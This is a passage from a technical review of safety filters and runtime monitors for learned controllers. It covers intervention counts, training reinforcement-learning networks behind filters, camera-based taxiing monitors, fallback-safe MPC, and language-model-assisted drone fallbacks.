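Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $r$ gives the radius of a 95% confidence interval:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 3000}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.689}{6000}} \approx 0.0248.$$

An observed average of 97.2% therefore gives a lower bound of 94.7% on the expected acceptance rate. The interval is cautious because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible spread between runs. A normal approximation would give a radius of at most about 0.006 at this acceptance rate. For the 300-run comparison of cost tests, Hoeffding's radius is about 0.078, far too small to explain the jump from 4.4% to 97.1%.

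The bound holds for one fixed network, run with the same filter in the same simulator, from starting states drawn in the same way, all of which allowed a solver to find an admissible plan. If the engineer retrains the network, the old runs provide no bound for the new version. For all twelve networks' intervals to hold together with 95% confidence, each would need a radius of about 0.032.

The bound also applies to an average over runs. An average of 97.2% could come from a network that has a few proposals rejected in every run, or from one that has none rejected in 97.2% of runs and all rejected in the rest. The second network cannot handle a class of starting states, but its certified average would be the same. Clement and colleagues derive a similar bound for the difference in cost from MPC, and the safety guarantee depends on neither bound.

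### Changing the horizon, the terminal set or the filter's objective

The horizon can matter as much as the cost test. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) simulates a car with four possible parking places. At each step, the learned policy outputs one weighted plan per parking place. The simplest filter tested looks for a collision-free trajectory close to the plan with the highest weight.

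In an open layout, the car never parked in 50 runs when this filter planned 10 steps (one second) ahead. With the same policy, it parked in all 50 runs when the filter planned 20 steps ahead. No run ended in a collision, and with the shorter horizon the car stalled. The filter's setting caused those 50 failures, so they are not evidence against the policy.

A longer horizon did not help when a wall blocked the way to the parking places the policy favoured. In a typical run the car stopped near the wall, and it never parked in 50 runs at either horizon. Jun and Joa changed the filter's objective to search for a safe trajectory that is likely under all four plans combined, so the car can turn towards another parking place when the favoured one is out of reach. With this change the car parked in 48 of 50 runs at 10 steps and in all 50 at 20 steps. Unlike the filters with a stored backup, their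 filter has no terminal set and no proof that it will always find a safe plan. The study measures success instead of acceptance, so it shows that the filter's design can cause failures but not how often the filter changed an action.

Looking further ahead can make a filter more or less permissive, depending on what it checks. Extra steps give the machine more time to reach a terminal set if its plan has to end in one, but they also give a monitor that only looks for trouble more chances to find some. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied how far a driving monitor looked ahead, from one step to eight. Going from one step to two raised the rejection rate in runs without injected faults from 0.01 to 0.05 and the fallback figure from 0.17 to 0.67, while mission success fell from 0.83 to 0.67.

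Looking ahead only one or two steps was nevertheless too short in the paper's main test. The monitor reacted too late, triggered the fallback often and still failed to keep the mission achievable. Four steps gave the best compromise. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also found that an intermediate horizon worked best, for a simulated robot on flat and uneven ground. Looking ahead one step tended to reduce success under stronger disturbances, 50 steps could make the filter too cautious, and 25 was the most consistent choice. The best horizon depends on the machine and the task, so a rejection count measured at one horizon is a poor guide to the count at another.

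Engineers can also enlarge the terminal set, as *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) does while a policy is still learning. The filter adds states from which it has already found an admissible plan, which should make it less restrictive over time. But the known terminal controller may not work in the added states, so if the solver keeps failing until the stored plan runs out, the implementation applies the learned policy's action unchecked. The paper does not report how often the filter would have intervened with the original terminal set, so the effect on acceptance remains unmeasured.

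Frauenknecht and colleagues compare their filter with an earlier one on the same three simulated tasks. On the drone, their filter changed the action in 80.9 to 100% of time steps, depending on the training run, while the earlier filter did so in 0 to 38.6%. Their filter also allowed fewer constraint violations during training. Each policy learned alongside its own filter, so the difference cannot come from the filters alone. They add that any change counts, however small, so the actions taken may be almost identical to those the policy proposed even when the intervention rate is near 100%.

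### Training the network on the filter's own tests

Imitation training minimises the difference between the network's plan and the solver's, which the filter doesn't measure. Clement and colleagues train the network on what the filter measures by running each plan through the dynamics model during training and computing one penalty for each of the filter's three triggers.

1. The first penalty is the square of the largest constraint violation along the predicted trajectory.
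2. The second is the square of the relative distance by which the last predicted state misses the terminal set.
3. The third compares costs at the next state. Let $x^+$ be the state that the plan's first action leads to, $\hat J^+$ the cost of the network's new proposal from there, and $\tilde J^+$ the cost of the old plan after the usual shift. The penalty is

$$\max\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat J^+ - \tilde J^+}{\tilde J^+} + \mu\right\}.$$

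With the small positive margin $\mu$, a new proposal avoids the penalty only if its cost is clearly lower than the old plan's. The program replaces the denominator with a fixed minimum when $\tilde J^+$ is tiny, for the same reason that the filter needs a tolerance. The training also minimises the MPC cost itself, and a final stage concentrates on behaviour near the target.

The network learns without solver plans, although Clement and colleagues used a solver to discard starting states that had no admissible plan. Training took 0.2 to 1.7 hours on a graphics processor. Hose and colleagues needed 37 hours to train their quadcopter network, after using about 4,100 processor-core hours to compute the plans for it to imitate.

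The table compares recurrent networks trained in the two ways, starting from the same sampled states and running without a filter.

| System | Runs completed, trained on the filter's tests (%) | Runs completed, trained by imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 96.9 | 82.8 |
| Robot arm | 91.3 | 0 |

Clement and colleagues attribute the zero to the lack of training plans that begin with the arm already moving. The other method partly makes up for this lack automatically, because it computes the third penalty from a new plan that the network generates starting at $x^+$, where the arm has usually begun to move.

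The comparison on the arm therefore changes both the training objective and the states from which the network practises planning. Adding solver plans that start with the arm already moving would show how much of the gap each change causes. Until someone does that, the zero is evidence only against imitation from resting states. The vehicle's gap of 14 points is probably closer to the method's advantage when imitation has reasonable data, though that comparison may also mix the two changes.

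The figures in the table are also for recurrent networks only. A recurrent network takes the predicted state as input at every step of its own plan, so it processes moving states during training even if no plan starts from one. A feedforward network outputs the whole plan from the starting state alone. Clement and colleagues also trained feedforward networks in both ways, but the gains in the table should not be attributed to those networks.

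Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, come closer to isolating the effect of the training objective. They trained two versions of a network to steer a spacecraft towards another one, past a spherical no-go zone and into a narrow approach cone. Both learned with DAgger, in which the network partly steers in simulation and the MPC expert supplies the right action for every state reached. This largely removes the problem of states missing from the training data. One version learned from imitation alone, while the other was also penalized whenever its action would break one of the filter's conditions.

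In 50 simulated runs, the filter made smaller corrections to the second network. The filter was the same for both networks, so the difference reflects the training. Imitation alone also reduced the violations, because the expert respected the constraints, and Meinert and colleagues accept that it might catch up given more rounds of training. The extra penalty may therefore do more to reduce the data a network needs than to improve its final performance.

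*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates ordinary imitation steps with blocks of safety steps during training. In the safety steps, the network learns to output the nearest permitted action in place of an unsafe one. The motivation is that frequent or large interventions can take a machine far from its intended behaviour.

### Training the network behind a filter

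Researchers can also leave the filter on while the network learns by trial and error. The network then adapts to the filter, which can help. In *FAITH* (2026), a simulation study of learned filters for systems with many state variables, performance fell when the training ignored the filter's effect on the actions. Safety also fell slightly, possibly because the network proposed more unsafe actions, which made it harder to train a good filter.

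A network that has adapted to its filter may be unsafe without it. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trained controllers for three simulated agents moving among four obstacles, then removed the filter. With one common learning algorithm, agents collided in 98.3% of runs. The paper attributes this to *action aliasing*, where the filter turns many different proposals into the same safe action. Those proposals all get the same reward, so the network doesn't learn to prefer the safe ones. With a second algorithm, which stays closer to the actions in its recorded data, agents collided in 8.0% of runs.

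When the training also taught the networks to reproduce the filter's corrections, the collisions in that setting stopped. With 16 agents instead of three, which was more crowded than anything in training, these networks collided in 2 to 13% of runs, while networks that hadn't been taught the corrections collided in every run. An engineer who trains a network behind a filter therefore has to test it with the filter off, because a filtered run can be free of collisions even if the network never learned to avoid them.

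## Benchmarks and training runs that count interventions without giving reasons

Most studies of safety filters report how often the filter acted but not why. A count of zero is the easiest to interpret, because a run without interventions is the same as an unfiltered one. Counts can also help compare two networks that perform the same task with the same filter. A single high count is much harder to interpret, because the network, the filter or the task could have caused it.

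### A high count without a learned controller

A simulation without learning shows how much the task can affect the intervention rate. In *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments under Acceleration Limits*, Rahmadiansah (2026) simulated a quadrotor following a fixed path at constant altitude. An ordinary tracking controller computed each acceleration from the path and the errors in position and velocity. A safety filter then applied the nearest acceleration that met a barrier condition for each nearby obstacle and stayed within 2.5 m/s² in each horizontal direction. The applied command differed from the tracking controller's at 40.8% of recorded times with three obstacles and 26.2% with one.

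Without the barrier conditions, the tracking controller followed the three-obstacle path well, with a root-mean-square distance of 4.4 cm from it. But the path led through the obstacles, so accurate tracking meant a collision. A neural network that imitated this controller perfectly would have produced the same 40.8%.

The figure covers both barrier corrections and commands beyond the acceleration limit. The limit probably contributed little, since it altered only 0.09% of commands when the barrier conditions were off, and raising it from 2 to 3 m/s² lowered the combined figure only from 41.3% to 40.7%.

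Changing the task changed the count much more. The filter or the limit altered 35.9% of commands when the quadrotor had to cover the same path at 0.6 times the normal speed, and 52.5% at 1.6 times. Lowering the acceleration limit to 0.75 m/s² raised the share to 57.2%, because the quadrotor had to start each detour earlier and correct for longer.

At an acceleration limit of 0.5 m/s², the share of times the command changed fell to 35.3%, the lowest of the six limits tested, but the quadrotor flew into an obstacle. Ranking the six runs by how rarely the command changed would therefore put the run that crashed first. At 352 recorded times in that run, no permitted acceleration satisfied the barrier conditions, and the program applied the tracking command, reduced to the limit.

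### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

In *reinforcement learning*, a network tries out actions and receives a numerical reward after each one, and the training algorithm makes actions that lead to high rewards more likely. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways to keep the network safe while it learns. The two tasks were balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a simulated quadrotor at a fixed point while random disturbances pushed it. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane, so it had six state variables and two commands.

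The filter could change the network's choice in three ways.

- *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, either a random safe action or the action of a backup controller.
- *Projection* applies the safe action closest to the proposal.
- *Masking* lets the network choose only among safe actions. For continuous commands, the program rescales the network's whole range to the safe range. If a command can run from 0 to 10 but only 4 to 6 is safe, an output of 10 becomes 6 and an output of 5 remains 5.

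All three used the same precomputed safe set. Krasowski and colleagues trained networks with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each combination.

For replacement and projection, the intervention rate was the share of time steps in which the filter altered the action. Masking needed another definition because the network never outputs an unsafe action to count. Krasowski and colleagues compared the average size of the set of safe actions during a run with its size at the target state. Their printed formula divides the first by the second, which would give a high "intervention rate" when the network has the most actions to choose from. The published values look more like one minus that ratio, because masked networks that balanced the pendulum as well as any others had a rate of 0, while the printed ratio would be about 1 near the upright position. Under either formula, the rate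 for masking measures something different from the rate for replacement.

On average, replacement had the lowest intervention rate and the highest reward. For the trained quadrotor networks, the average of the five algorithms' published mean intervention rates is about 8% of time steps with random replacement and 37% with projection.

Part of this gap comes from the filter's own corrections. Suppose a policy driving a car toward a wall proposes accelerating too hard. Projection substitutes the largest acceleration that still leaves the car able to stop, so at the next step the filter must override anything short of full braking. Replacement substitutes a random safe action, which usually leaves some room, so the next proposal is more likely to pass. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe proposals in a row left the projected system with very few safe actions. One bad proposal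 can therefore add several interventions to the count under projection but only one under replacement.

A lower override rate often went with a higher reward, but not always. With the algorithm TD3, the filter overrode 5% of steps when it used the backup controller and 26% when it used projection, yet the average rewards were almost the same (−0.26 and −0.25, where closer to zero is better).

### Learning from an overridden action

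When a filter overrides the network during training, the machine carries out a different action from the one the network proposed, and the algorithm has to learn from the result. Krasowski and colleagues tried four ways of recording these steps for training.

The simplest training record pairs the network's proposed action with the reward earned by the executed action. Suppose the network proposes accelerating towards a wall, but the filter brakes instead and earns a reward of 1. The record then assigns that reward to accelerating. Proposing to brake would have earned the same reward, so training doesn't favor braking. A penalty for being overridden fixes this. With a penalty of 0.1, the record assigns accelerating a reward of 0.9, and the network gradually learns to brake.

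A third kind of record contains the executed action instead of the proposed one, and the fourth uses both this record and the penalised one.

Averaged over the five algorithms, the penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate, but results varied widely between algorithms. The table gives the share of time steps in which the filter overrode the trained quadrotor networks, first without the penalty in training and then with it. PPO, SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

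| Algorithm | Projection (%) | Random replacement (%) | Replacement by backup controller (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 47 → 44 | 23 → 10 | 27 → 8 |
| PPO, fixed list of actions | 46 → 2 | 2 → 0 | 41 → 1 |
| TD3 | 26 → 26 | 12 → 13 | 5 → 5 |
| SAC | 52 → 49 | 5 → 5 | 17 → 4 |

With the fifth algorithm, DQN, the penalty reduced overrides under projection from 12% to 0, but with TD3 it had no visible effect. The individual means are also imprecise. For example, the 46% for PPO with a fixed list of actions under projection has a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

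Recording the executed action worked badly with PPO. Under random replacement, the filter overrode networks trained this way in 82 to 86% of steps. PPO is an *on-policy* algorithm, which assumes that the current network chose all the actions in its data, but the filter had chosen many of them. TD3 and SAC are *off-policy* and can learn from actions that something else chose. Their override rates with the same kind of record were 5 to 7%.

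In one case, the network trained without a filter did better. PPO with a fixed list of actions and no filter during training broke no constraints in the final quadrotor tests and had an average reward of −0.11, while the same algorithm trained with projection but no penalty reached only −0.34. The second network's intervention rate of 46% was therefore partly a result of how it was trained, since the algorithm could solve the task safely.

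### Networks that depend on their filter

Penalizing a network for triggering the filter trains it to avoid the trigger, but not necessarily to be safe. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained ten networks for each of 88 set-ups and tested all 880 with the filter on and off. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions.

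A network had to steer a spacecraft from rest, 100 to 150 m from another one, to within 20 m of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. Filters that could override the network enforced a speed limit, which was about 0.4 m/s at 100 m and fell as the spacecraft got closer. Some filters switched to a backup controller, while others changed the network's action only as much as needed. Each type came in two versions, one that checked a precomputed safe set and one that simulated the backup controller. In some set-ups, the network lost 0.001 reward for each overridden step, compared with a reward of 1 for docking.

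The table covers two-dimensional docking with PPO. Each row averages 1,000 test runs with the filter on and 1,000 with it off.

| Filter in training | Penalty | Steps overridden per run | Docked, filter on (%) | Docked, filter off (%) | Steps in violation per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, precomputed set | no | 242.0 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 154.9 |
| Switching, precomputed set | yes | 1.1 | 88.2 | 89.2 | 1.2 |
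| Switching, simulated backup | no | 137.1 | 92.0 | 34.1 | 147.8 |
| Switching, simulated backup | yes | 108.1 | 73.1 | 46.0 | 147.6 |
| Smallest change, precomputed set | no | 287.8 | 95.7 | 23.2 | 126.8 |
| Smallest change, precomputed set | yes | 198.6 | 93.3 | 79.7 | 152.8 |

With the precomputed set and switching, the penalty cut interventions from 242 per run to about one. It also cut violations in runs without the filter, from 155 steps per run to about one, so the networks had learned the speed limit themselves. The penalised networks took twice as long to dock, 710 steps instead of 349. The unpenalised networks had probably flown as fast as the filter allowed and relied on it to brake.

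Hamilton and colleagues call a network dependent if its reward and success rate drop sharply without the filter. The unpenalised networks trained with the precomputed set and switching were independent by that criterion, since they docked almost as often without the filter. However, they broke the speed limits in about two thirds of their unfiltered steps. Testing only the success rate can therefore overlook a network's dependence on its filter for safety.

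When the switching filter simulated its backup, the networks clearly depended on it. Their docking rate fell from 92.0% to 34.1% without the filter, and the penalty barely reduced interventions. In three dimensions with the same type of filter, however, the penalty cut interventions from 153 per run to one in a thousand runs, and the networks docked in 91.9% of runs with the filter off. Even within one set-up, some of the ten networks became dependent and others did not. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that networks sometimes come to rely on the filter, and attribute much of the difference to the random seed.

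Agents trained with SAC, the off-policy algorithm, depended less on the filter. But they seldom docked with or without a filter, so removing it could hardly lower their success rate. The rewards had been chosen for PPO, which may explain their failure to dock.

Hamilton and colleagues also tried recording the executed action instead of the proposed one. In two-dimensional docking with the precomputed set and switching, the filter then overrode PPO networks at practically every step, and none of the networks ever docked. This agrees with the poor results Krasowski and colleagues had with PPO.

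The most reliable networks learned with no filter and a penalty for each actual violation. This was possible only because speeding or crashing a simulated spacecraft does no damage. Hamilton and colleagues trained a separate group of such networks for each filter and then tested it behind that filter, so the filters can be compared. In two-dimensional docking, every group averaged about one step in violation per unfiltered run. The two switching filters intervened in 0.6 and 1.0 steps per run and the two smallest-change filters in 135 and 138, so the counts for equally safe networks differed by a factor of more than 100.

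In three dimensions, the smallest-change filter that simulated its backup overrode such networks at every step. The networks docked in 3.4% of runs with this filter and in 79.6% without it. Three groups of networks that had trained behind the filter in different ways had the same average reward, run length and docking rate to four decimal places. Evidently the network's output made no difference to the flight, which suggests a fault in the filter or its backup. An engineer who saw only the 100% intervention rate might have blamed the networks instead.

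Even a count of zero interventions needs a check that the filter and the safety measure test the same condition. With the precomputed set and switching in three dimensions, the filter never intervened in 1,000 runs with the networks trained without a filter. With the filter off, the same networks averaged 0.9 steps in violation per run. If the filter and the violation counter had tested the same condition, runs without interventions would also have had no violations, so the filter must have allowed something that the counter recorded as a violation.

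### Later work on training behind a filter

The experiments on dependence were run in simulation. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) also included flights with a small real drone, a Crazyflie 2.0. It compared several ways of including the filter in training with the usual practice of adding it afterwards. A controller trained without the filter can work against it, which degrades performance and can cause chattering. Including the filter in training let the controller learn to account for it and improved performance.

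*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that using a filter during training does not lower the network's eventual performance if the filter is permissive enough. A stricter filter may block harmless actions that the best safe controller needs. In the paper's experiments, SAC reached nearly the same reward with two different filters on a navigation task called *Goal*. A competing method, which treats safety as a constraint on the learning problem, did substantially worse with the same amount of training. The filters also sped up learning by preventing useless unsafe exploration, and the speedup was larger on a task called *Circle* than on *Goal*.

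This theorem is consistent with the dependence that Hamilton and colleagues found. It concerns the network and the filter working together, and the pair can perform as well as possible even if the filter does all the braking.

In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a network chooses both a command and the time until the next one, and longer intervals save communication. Removing the filter's override and the penalty for it shortened the average interval from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a quadrotor and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart that balances a pole. The size of the state, which measures how far the machine strays, doubled on the cart-pole and tripled on the quadrotor. The experiment removed the override and the penalty together, so it does not separate their effects.

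In another variant, the network controlled a pendulum at a fixed interval and chose only the command. The filter overrode the network in 80.6% of steps, and the system ended up behaving like a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller.

### Does abrupt switching itself harm learning?

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, co-written by Lui Sha of the Simplex architecture, argues that switching to a backup makes learning harder. Many algorithms improve a network by calculating how a small change in its action would change the expected reward. When a filter switches to its backup, the executed action no longer depends on the network, so this calculation gives zero. If the algorithm ignores the switch and treats the filter as part of the environment, different proposals can lead to the same executed action, a problem called action aliasing, and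 their rewards then don't distinguish better proposals from worse ones. An abrupt change of controller near the safety boundary also makes the estimates of future reward noisier.

The paper's alternative, AutoSafe, blends the two actions:

$$u = (1 - \lambda)\,u_{\text{net}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{safe}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the risk in the current state. While $\lambda$ is below 1, changing the network's action still changes what the machine does. The network's actions vary at random during training, and blending multiplies their variance by $(1-\lambda)^2$, so the machine explores less when the risk is higher.

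To choose the weight, let $\mu$ be the average safety margin of the network's actions in the current state, $\sigma$ their standard deviation and $m_{\text{safe}}$ the margin of the safe action. If the margin changes linearly between the two actions, the smallest weight that keeps the average $\beta$ standard deviations above zero is

$$\lambda = \frac{\beta\sigma - \mu}{m_{\text{safe}} - \mu + \beta\sigma},$$

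limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose that the network's actions leave a margin of 1 m on average, with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the safe action leaves 3 m. For $\beta = 2$ the weight is $1/4$. The blended action then has an average margin of 1.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.75 m, exactly the two standard deviations required. If the margins follow a normal distribution, about 2% of the blended actions would still be unsafe, which is why the design also allows a hard trigger.

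The linear assumption can fail badly. If a car is heading for an obstacle, the network may steer left and the safe controller right. Either action would avoid the obstacle, but with their average the car drives straight into it. The paper guarantees that a blend of two permitted commands stays within the actuator limits, which is much weaker than guaranteeing safety.

In simulation, AutoSafe learned stably, was as safe as standard filters, and matched or exceeded the task performance of other safe learning methods. It also learned on a real cart-pole. These results support the design as a whole, but they are weaker evidence that abruptness causes the trouble, because AutoSafe also intervenes earlier than an ordinary filter and reduces random exploration. Training networks at several fixed values of the parameter that sets how sharply the weight rises near the boundary, with everything else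 unchanged, would come closer to isolating the effect of abruptness.

The older experiments suggest the opposite. Replacement changes an action more abruptly than projection does, yet Krasowski and colleagues got better results with replacement. Hamilton and colleagues likewise found that networks trained with switching filters did better in the long run than those trained with smallest-change filters. They suggest that the network gathers more varied experience because a switching filter doesn't intervene until the last moment. With the penalty, their PPO networks learned to fly safely with a filter that switched abruptly, at least when the filter used a precomputed safe set. The missing learning signal may therefore do more harm than the jump in the action, and a penalty can supply some of that signal without smoothing.

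Blending would also make intervention counts harder to compare, because a filter that blends may change nearly every action slightly. The average and largest values of $\lambda$ over a run would better show how much of the control came from the safe controller.

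## Experiments with faulty sensing, where checks on the plan can miss the failure

The proofs for filters with a stored backup assume exact measurement, but many machines estimate part of their state with a neural network that processes camera images. If that network estimates the car's position incorrectly, an unsafe plan can pass all three tests.

The braking car from the earlier examples moves at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its camera network estimates that the wall is 21 m ahead, but the wall is really 18 m ahead. The driver now wants to stop one metre short of the wall, which would be after 20 m if the estimate were right. The learned controller's plan is to coast for one second and then brake fully for two, which stops the car after exactly 20 m. In the filter's simulation, this plan passes both safety tests and scores better than the stored backup, which stops the car after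 10 m. The filter accepts the plan, and the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

A correct estimate one second later wouldn't help, because the car would then be 8 m from the wall and need 10 m to stop. Until that estimate arrived, the log would contain only accepted proposals.

A second, independent sensor could expose the error, but there often isn't one. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), only machine learning can solve some essential perception tasks. Engineers have therefore built triggers that respond to the camera images, or to signs that the network is misreading them.

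### Aircraft that taxi by camera

TaxiNet is a neural network for steering an aircraft along a runway. It uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) looked for every starting state from which TaxiNet would steer a simulated Cessna off the runway within ten seconds.

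Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the runway's edge, counted as negative beyond the edge. Let $V_\tau(x)$ be the smallest value of $l$ during the next $\tau$ seconds if TaxiNet steers from $x$. The aircraft leaves the runway if this value falls to zero or below. Simulating a full run from each of a million starting states would have taken about 70 days. Reachability analysis avoids this by building long runs out of short ones:

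$$V_\tau(x) = \min\{\,l(x),\; V_{\tau-\Delta}(x')\,\}, \qquad V_0(x) = l(x),$$

where $x'$ is the state that TaxiNet's steering leads to after a short time $\Delta$. Once the value at $x'$ is known, one short step gives the value at $x$. Chakraborty and colleagues used the continuous-time version of this rule and trained a second network to satisfy it. They needed only one image and one steering command for each of about a million sampled states, and the whole computation took around 15 hours. Since a network represents $V$, the resulting unsafe region is an approximation.

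The aircraft failed in two main ways. If it started too close to the runway's edge, it could not turn back in time, especially when it pointed outwards and the camera had no clear view of the centreline. In other cases, TaxiNet mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft towards it. One such failure happened in the morning but not at night, when the marking was too dark to mislead the network. From other starting states, the aircraft failed only at night, because the centreline was also too dark.

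Chakraborty and colleagues then trained an image classifier to detect unsafe situations during taxiing. They labelled an image unsafe if the state it came from lay in the unsafe region, so the labels reflect what happens to the aircraft rather than how accurate TaxiNet's estimate is. From some states, TaxiNet made large errors and still kept the aircraft on the runway, while from others, small errors led it off. The researchers also tried raising an alarm whenever five separately trained copies of TaxiNet disagreed, but this worked poorly because in some states all five confidently gave wrong estimates.

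To limit missed failures, the researchers lowered the classifier's alarm threshold until it flagged 99.5% of the unsafe images in a calibration set. On test images from evenings, which were absent from the training data, this reduced the average share of missed unsafe images from 2.0% to 0.8% but raised the share of wrong classifications from 5.7% to 10.2%. On the San Francisco runway, also absent from the training data, the classifier flagged 99.9% of unsafe images, but false alarms made up more than a quarter of all images.

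The remaining misses have two sources. Near the boundary of the unsafe region, almost identical images can lead to opposite outcomes. One test runway also had yellow lines that confused TaxiNet. The classifier handled these lines badly because no training runway had any. A detector trained on known failures can thus miss a new kind of failure for the same reason that the controller fails.

Chakraborty and colleagues tried two fallbacks for when the classifier raises an alarm. One steers by a noisy satellite position, and the other keeps TaxiNet's steering but slows the aircraft by 0.01 m/s for each flagged image. With the slowing fallback, the unsafe region shrank from 25.75% to 14.83% of the starting states, a reduction of 42%.

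More than half of the unsafe region therefore remained, although the classifier missed few unsafe images. The fallback's slow braking may explain much of this. The system ran at 25 cycles per second, so even if every image raised an alarm, the aircraft would slow by only 0.25 m/s each second and would need 20 seconds and 50 m to stop from 5 m/s. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* found a similar weakness in a monitor that checks whether a car can still complete its route. In its failure analysis, the fallback fired but was insufficient in 30 cases, while detection was late or missing in nine.

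Retraining TaxiNet on images from the unsafe region also shrank that region by 20% without any fallback, though the retrained version did worse from some starting states.

### A fallback that does not need the camera

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that prepares for the camera network to fail. It keeps a fallback plan that uses only reliable measurements, such as speed from an internal sensor. Planning ahead matters because, although an aircraft that loses its camera estimate can still brake, a drone over a busy road can't simply land.

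The design starts with a bound on the perception error, which is the difference between the true and the estimated state. For a taxiing aircraft, the bound was 1.3 m in position and 7 degrees in heading. An error above the bound counts as a *perception fault*. The design also includes a *recovery set*, a set of states in which the machine can stay safe without the camera. For the aircraft, this means standing still, and for the drone, it can mean resting on the ground away from the road.

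At each step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan with the same first action. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set for every perception error within the bound. If a runtime monitor detects a fault at the next step, the controller follows the fallback plan it computed before the alarm. This resembles a stored backup plan, except that a suspicious image, rather than a bad proposal, triggers the switch.

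A smaller error bound makes driving less conservative but the switch to the fallback more frequent. With a bound of 3 m, the car from the opening example would have to plan for a wall 18 m away, so its controller would reject the plan that stops after 20 m. The car would also stop 3 m too early whenever the estimate was right. With a bound of 1 m, it could park closer, but the monitor would have to detect the same 3 m error as a fault.

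The monitor uses an *anomaly score*, which should be high for images unlike those in the training data. In the aircraft test, the score came from an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is usually worse for unfamiliar images.

Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold from trial runs in which they knew the true state. From each run with a fault, they took the score at the moment of the first fault. Taking only one score per run keeps the scores independent, since successive images in a run are closely related. Suppose there are 49 such scores and the monitor may miss at most 10% of faults. To account for the small sample, the method subtracts $1/(49+1)$, or 2%, from this limit, which leaves 8%. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever a new score exceeds the four lowest of the 49. A useful guarantee of at most 5% missed faults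 needs at least 20 recorded faults.

This calibration limits missed faults but not false alarms. If the anomaly score is unrelated to the perception error, the monitor meets its guarantee by raising alarms nearly all the time. The guarantee weakens if operating conditions differ from those in the trial runs.

In the aircraft simulation, Sinha and colleagues trained the camera network on 40,000 images from clear mornings and tested it in rain, snow and darkness. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The rate of missed faults stayed below the allowed limit at every setting. False alarms, meaning alarms in runs with no perception fault, were close to zero even when the monitor was allowed to miss only 5% of faults. With the limit set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway.

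They also simulated the same runs without the fallback. In over 80% of the runs in which it fired, the aircraft would have left the runway. Up to a fifth of the stops were therefore unnecessary, although almost none were false alarms by the study's definition. In most of the unnecessary stops, the camera network's error must have exceeded the bound but would not have taken the aircraft off the runway. The classifier for TaxiNet avoids this mismatch by learning from outcomes, but it needs a simulator that can show what happens to the aircraft after each image.

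Tests on a simulated drone illustrate the need to plan the fallback in advance. When the drone's vision failed during a landing, fallback-safe MPC aborted and flew away, while a controller that assumed reliable vision crashed. When the drone had to cross a road, fallback-safe MPC kept a landing site on the near side within reach until it found a safe way to the far side. Another controller, which searched for a landing plan only after the fault, came down on the road. These tests used a perfect monitor, so they are evidence for the planning method but not for fault detection.

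### Dangers that no constraint describes

A drone can measure its state exactly and follow a plan that meets every constraint, yet still land on a burning roof if the constraints don't rule that out. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) extends fallback-safe MPC to such cases with a system called AESOP.

AESOP compares a description of the current scene with scenes from earlier, uneventful operation. If it finds no similar scene, it queries a large language model about whether the drone should continue or take one of several recovery options. The query takes time, so the controller plans recovery paths that share their first actions, which keeps every option available until the model responds.

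When GPT-4 reasoned step by step about text descriptions of air taxi scenes, it recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies and needlessly chose a fallback for 10% of the harmless ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 65% and 6%. In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP always reached the landing site that the language model chose. Fallback-safe MPC, which does not account for the model's delay, reached it in 23% of flights. A planner that searched for a recovery path only after the alarm reached it in 15%.

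The 100% figure measures whether the drone could reach the chosen site, not whether the choice was right. It also assumes that the language model answers within 1.5 seconds. On the computer used for the real drone, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to give a step-by-step answer. AESOP's guarantee does not cover late answers.

Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, moved the slow reasoning ahead of the alarm. Their system, FORTRESS, uses large models during normal flight to suggest landing sites and list possible dangers. After a separate monitor raises the alarm, a fast comparison marks the places that resemble a listed danger, and a planner finds a path around them. On a drone's onboard computer, the comparison took 0.011 seconds and the planning about 1.3 seconds. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for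 Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) groups FORTRESS with AESOP as designs that use large models for fallbacks at run time.

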